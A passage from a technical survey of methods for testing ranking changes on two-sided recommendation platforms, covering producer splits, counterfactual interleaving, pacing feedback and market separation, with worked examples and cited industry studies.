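Paid promotion has a similar problem. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, point out that when a creator has one budget for all viewers, showing the creator's content to treated viewers changes how much of the budget is left for the others. For an exposure target, the platform can solve this by counting exposure separately for each half of the users.

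### Splitting producers

An alternative test, which applies the new ranking rule to a random half of the producers, can show a large benefit from a rule that has no effect when applied to all of them. Suppose ten equally relevant producers share 1,000 slots, and the new rule adds the same small bonus to the score of every producer it covers. If it covers all ten, nothing changes and each producer gets about 100 slots. If it covers only five, those five outrank the others everywhere and get 200 slots each, while the other five get none.

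Zhan and colleagues measured this bias on Weixin Channels, a short-video service, over eight days in 2024. They split viewers and creators into three separate markets of equal size. One market used a new algorithm for promoted videos, one used the old algorithm, and the third applied the new algorithm to a random half of its creators. In the third market, videos from that half received 56% of the exposure. They also reached different kinds of viewers, with gaps of 7–9% on four characteristics that predict engagement.

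The comparison between the two uniform markets was the benchmark. On one of three engagement measures, it showed that the new algorithm was worse, while the simple comparison of creators in the third market showed a significant improvement. On another measure, the benchmark showed no significant effect, but the simple comparison again showed an improvement.

Zhan and colleagues also corrected the bias statistically. They trained one model to predict which of 15 candidate videos the platform would show, depending on which were treated, and used other models to predict viewers' reactions. They then estimated the results if every creator were treated and if none were. These estimates were close to the benchmark on all three measures. However, the method takes the supply of videos as given, so it cannot show whether creators would post more or leave.

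### Merging two rankings

Counterfactual interleaving tries to give each producer the position it would have if its own group's ranking rule applied to everyone. Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces*, developed it and tested it on Facebook Marketplace. For each request, the system follows these steps:

1. Rank all the items with the old rule.
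2. Rank all the items again with the new rule.
3. Give each control producer's items their positions from the first ranking, and each treated producer's items their positions from the second.
4. Where two items claim the same position, choose which goes first and move the other down.

In this example, A to D come from large producers, and E and F from small ones. The new rule is a fair ranking that moves E and F up.

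| Item | Old position | Fair position | Group | Position it should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Treated | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | Control | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | Treated | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | Control | 4 |
| E | 5 | 2 | Treated | 2 |
| F | 6 | 4 | Control | 6 |

B and E both belong in second place, and no item belongs in third. The merged list is therefore A, B, E, D, C, F or A, E, B, D, C, F, with only one item one position out of place. E appears about where full rollout would put it, while F stays where it would be without the fair ranking. Over many users, the platform can compare the orders, uploads and departures of treated small producers with those of control ones.

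Ha-Thuc and colleagues kept conflicts rare by putting only about 1% of sellers in the two groups. The other sellers still appeared in the lists, but the analysis ignored them. On a smaller platform, such a test would include so few producers that it could detect only large effects.

LinkedIn's version, UniCoRn (Unifying Counterfactual Rankings), allows larger groups, so a test can detect smaller effects. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) describes the method. When two items conflict, UniCoRn orders them at random. Its merged list minimizes the sum of squared differences from the intended positions.

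The second ranking is the main computational load, which can be heavy when the system has to score many producers. The load also depends on what the two rules share. In one LinkedIn test, the new system only added a source of candidates, so engineers could derive the old ranking by deleting those candidates from the new one. Testing a fair re-ranking method against plain relevance also takes little computation, because both rankings use the same relevance scores and the second needs only an extra sort.

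Every user sees a merged list, so this design cannot measure how much relevance users would lose under full rollout. Measuring this requires a separate test that splits users into groups.

### How to break ties

A random order looks fair, but it can favour one group of producers. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, propose two principles for merging the lists:

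- **Consistency:** an item that its own group's rule ranks at position j must have the same chance of each final position, whichever group it belongs to.
- **Monotonicity:** an item that its group's rule ranks higher must receive at least as much attention on average as one that the rule ranks lower.

In the example with six items, suppose each producer has a 10% chance of being treated and is otherwise a control. When B is a control, E is treated only 10% of the time, but when E is treated, B is a control 90% of the time. If a coin toss settles each conflict over second place, a control B gets that place 95% of the time and a treated E only 55%, so the test is biased against the fair ranking.

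Wang and Ba derive a tie-breaking rule that satisfies both principles. If each item would rank lower under the other group's rule, as B and E would, the control item goes first with a probability equal to the treated share of producers. B then goes first in 10% of conflicts, and both items get second place in 91% of cases. If both items would rank higher under the other group's rule, the control item goes first with a probability equal to the control share. If one would rank higher and the other lower, the one that would rank lower goes first.

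In a constructed example with four items, coin tosses select the wrong ranking. Two items are worth 1.0 each and two are worth 0.9 each, and users notice only the top two positions. The old rule puts one item of each value in those positions, while the new rule puts both 1.0 items there. The table shows the expected totals with half the producers in each group.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
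| True value if the rule applies to everyone | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Measured with coin tosses | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| Measured with Wang and Ba's rule | 1.90 | 1.975 |

The corrected design selects the better ranking but still understates its advantage by a quarter. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that if one of the tested rankings orders items by their true value, the best ranking will not appear worse than the others. A platform testing an exposure target also needs an accurate estimate of the size of the effect on producers, which the two principles do not guarantee.

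Before adopting the new rule, LinkedIn used UniCoRn to recommend people to follow or connect with. Wang and Ba report that UniCoRn had put about 85% of creators in the wrong position, typically off by two or three places. They give no comparable figure for the new design, which also cannot place every creator correctly when two items are assigned the same position.

### Pacing and exposure controllers

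Even a perfect merging rule can give misleading results if past exposure affects later rankings. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, studied this problem at Tencent. They use the term pacing algorithm for any rule that adjusts a seller's score according to its running total of spending, sales or appearances. The adjusted score is:

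r = Ψ(S, ê)

Here ê is the estimated score before adjustment and S is the running total. Ψ falls or stays the same as S grows. Exposure controllers such as FairWG and FairCo fit this description because they boost producers less as those producers catch up.

Suppose a pacing rule subtracts 0.001 points for each past appearance, and in a test, treated sellers have appeared 200 times and control sellers 100 times. When the system calculates the treatment ranking for all sellers, treated sellers have a penalty of 0.20 and control sellers 0.10. After a full rollout, all sellers might have 200 appearances, with the extra ones taken from ordinary posts, so their penalties would be equal. The test's treatment ranking therefore places treated sellers too low, and its control ranking places control sellers too high.

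Zhu and colleagues derive the direction of the bias when the true effect is positive.

| What the test changes | Pacing | Splitting sellers | Counterfactual interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well items perform | No | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| The ranking rule | No | Biased | Unbiased |
| How well items perform | Yes | Too low | Too low |
| The ranking rule | Yes | Direction unclear | Too low |

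The results for interleaving do not account for conflicts over positions. For a new ranking rule with pacing, the proof also assumes that the rule multiplies every seller's score by the same factor. An exposure target violates this assumption because it favours some producers over others, and the bias can then reverse direction.

For example, suppose a platform treats a tenth of its small producers, and its controller measures the exposure of all small producers as a group. The untreated nine-tenths keep 9% of all slots. To bring the group to 20%, the controller would have to give the treated tenth the other 11%, but those producers would get only 2% after a full rollout. The test would greatly exaggerate their gain.

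A platform could avoid this by having the controller add up exposure in the complete fair rankings, which counterfactual interleaving already produces for every request, instead of in the merged lists. This works when the correction depends on exposure alone, but it works only partly when the method also learns from clicks or spending, because the platform can't observe those for lists it didn't show.

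Zhu and colleagues also ran a live test on Tencent's advertising recommendations. The existing system lowered an ad's score when earlier estimates had exceeded its actual results, and raised it when they had been too low. The new version limited the size of these adjustments. With 10% of ads in each group, counterfactual interleaving showed that the new version reduced advertising spending by 23%, views by 27% and sales value by 21%. Simulations and A/A tests (comparisons in which both groups get the same system) had consistently indicated that counterfactual interleaving was the better test method.

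The adjustments for treated and other ads were almost identical at the start of the day, but those for treated ads had fallen noticeably by the end. This is good evidence of feedback, but weaker evidence that the new version was better, because the study had no live benchmark like the separate markets on Weixin. The correction of estimates that produced the feedback also differs somewhat from the pacing rules in the model.

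Zhu and colleagues recommend a simple check during a test. The platform compares the average ranking of treated and control sellers under one ranking rule, then under the other. Because sellers are assigned to groups at random, the two groups' averages should stay similar under each rule, and a growing gap indicates that feedback may have made the test invalid. The check does not correct the estimate.

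### Separating the market

Another way to prevent interference is to split users and producers together, so that treated users see only treated producers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design at the short-video company Kuaishou to test DualRec, which selects 200 suitable users for each new video. The platform set aside 2% of exposure for these matches. DualRec comes close to guaranteeing exposure, but a video may not get 200 views, partly because about 18% of the selected users did not visit the next day.

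In a seven-day test, the first version of DualRec raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 views by 11.7%, compared with a system that already favoured new videos. In a 21-day test of the final version, the number of creators posting each day was 2.9% higher by the end. Chen and colleagues say that user satisfaction, measured by daily active users and viewing time, did not fall in any of their experiments, but they give no figures. The tests are good evidence that extra exposure encourages creators to post, but they do not show how small a drop in user satisfaction the platform could have detected.

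Separating viewers and creators into isolated groups also changes the market being measured. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran tests at Snap in which every group had the same recommendation policy. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers, but one could see new posts from 70% of creators and the other from only 10%. Viewers in the second group spent 12.3% less time on this content and completed 19.0% fewer stories. For 2% of viewers with 2% of creators, the reductions were 29.8% and 41.8%.

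Shen and colleagues model the loss as 1 − p^(1/α), where p is the share of the catalogue that remains and α is estimated from the data. With their estimates, splitting the platform in half would reduce viewing time for new posts by 4.5% and completed stories by 7.3%. The formula underestimated the loss for the 2% group, so it is less reliable for very small markets.

If both groups in a test have equally small catalogues, this loss mostly cancels out in the comparison, but it may not when the test concerns an exposure target, because a smaller catalogue can widen the score gaps between producers. Suppose large producers have 999 items, small producers have 99, and relevance scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best scores for a user average 0.999 and 0.99, a gap of 0.009. In a market with a tenth of the items, the gap is about 0.09, so the test would greatly overstate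 the relevance lost by showing a small producer's item.

The Snap tests also provide evidence of how producers respond to exposure. Creators in the market with 10% of viewers and 10% of creators received 32.1% less viewing time for new content than creators with access to 70% of viewers, and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the 2% market, viewing time was 46.3% lower and submissions 3.6% lower. De Pasquale and colleagues' model needs evidence about when creators leave. A test that sets different exposure targets for separate groups of creators could provide it, but might have to last for months.

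### Switching periods or places

A switchback experiment lets a platform keep its whole catalogue by switching everyone between the old and fair rankings at set times. If the platform switches every day, small producers get 10% of exposure one day and 20% the next. A seller who decides at the end of the month whether to stay has experienced an average of 15%. Daily switching can therefore measure immediate orders but not slower responses.

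The 30% problem can also return if the controller's count runs continuously, because the controller then has to give small producers 30% on fair days to make up for the 10% they get under the old ranking on other days. The platform needs a separate count for the fair periods, and each period must be at least as long as the target's horizon.

Longer periods give producers time to respond but provide fewer comparisons. If a platform switches rankings every month for a year, and small producers' monthly sales vary with a standard deviation of 10% for unrelated reasons, the margin of error for the difference in sales between the rankings is about 13 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues rejected period switching because outcomes on Weixin changed too much over time. *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms* (2025) adds that frequent changes can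 confuse users and distort their behaviour.

Using different rankings in different places lets each producer experience a single ranking for months. This suits restaurants or local services, whose customers mostly live nearby. With 20 cities, ten per ranking, and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in sales growth between cities, the margin of error for the difference in average growth between the rankings is about nine percentage points. The design is much less suitable for songs and videos, because a creator whose audience is spread across all 20 cities again experiences a mixture of the two rankings.

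Where geography doesn't separate the market, a platform can try to form clusters of users and producers who mostly deal with one another. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), Airbnb used clusters of listings to measure and reduce bias. But Wang and Ba warn that such tests have few independent units and that the results can depend on how the clusters are formed. Zhan and colleagues found Weixin's market too interconnected for this approach.

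*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compares six designs by adding simulated interference to public data. Its method selected splitting users for one advertising dataset, period switching for recommendation logs, and clusters for the KuaiRand video data. These choices depend on assumed strengths of interference and on the weights given to bias, precision and cost, so the KuaiRand result doesn't show that a real video platform could form usable clusters. The comparison does not include counterfactual interleaving.

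For a platform with local markets, the best option may be to vary the ranking by both city and period. Half the cities could start with the fair ranking and the other half with the old one, and all of them could swap after six months. Each city would serve as its own control, and seasonal changes would affect both rankings equally. Producers who left in the first six months might not return after the swap, so the platform should estimate departures using only data from before it.
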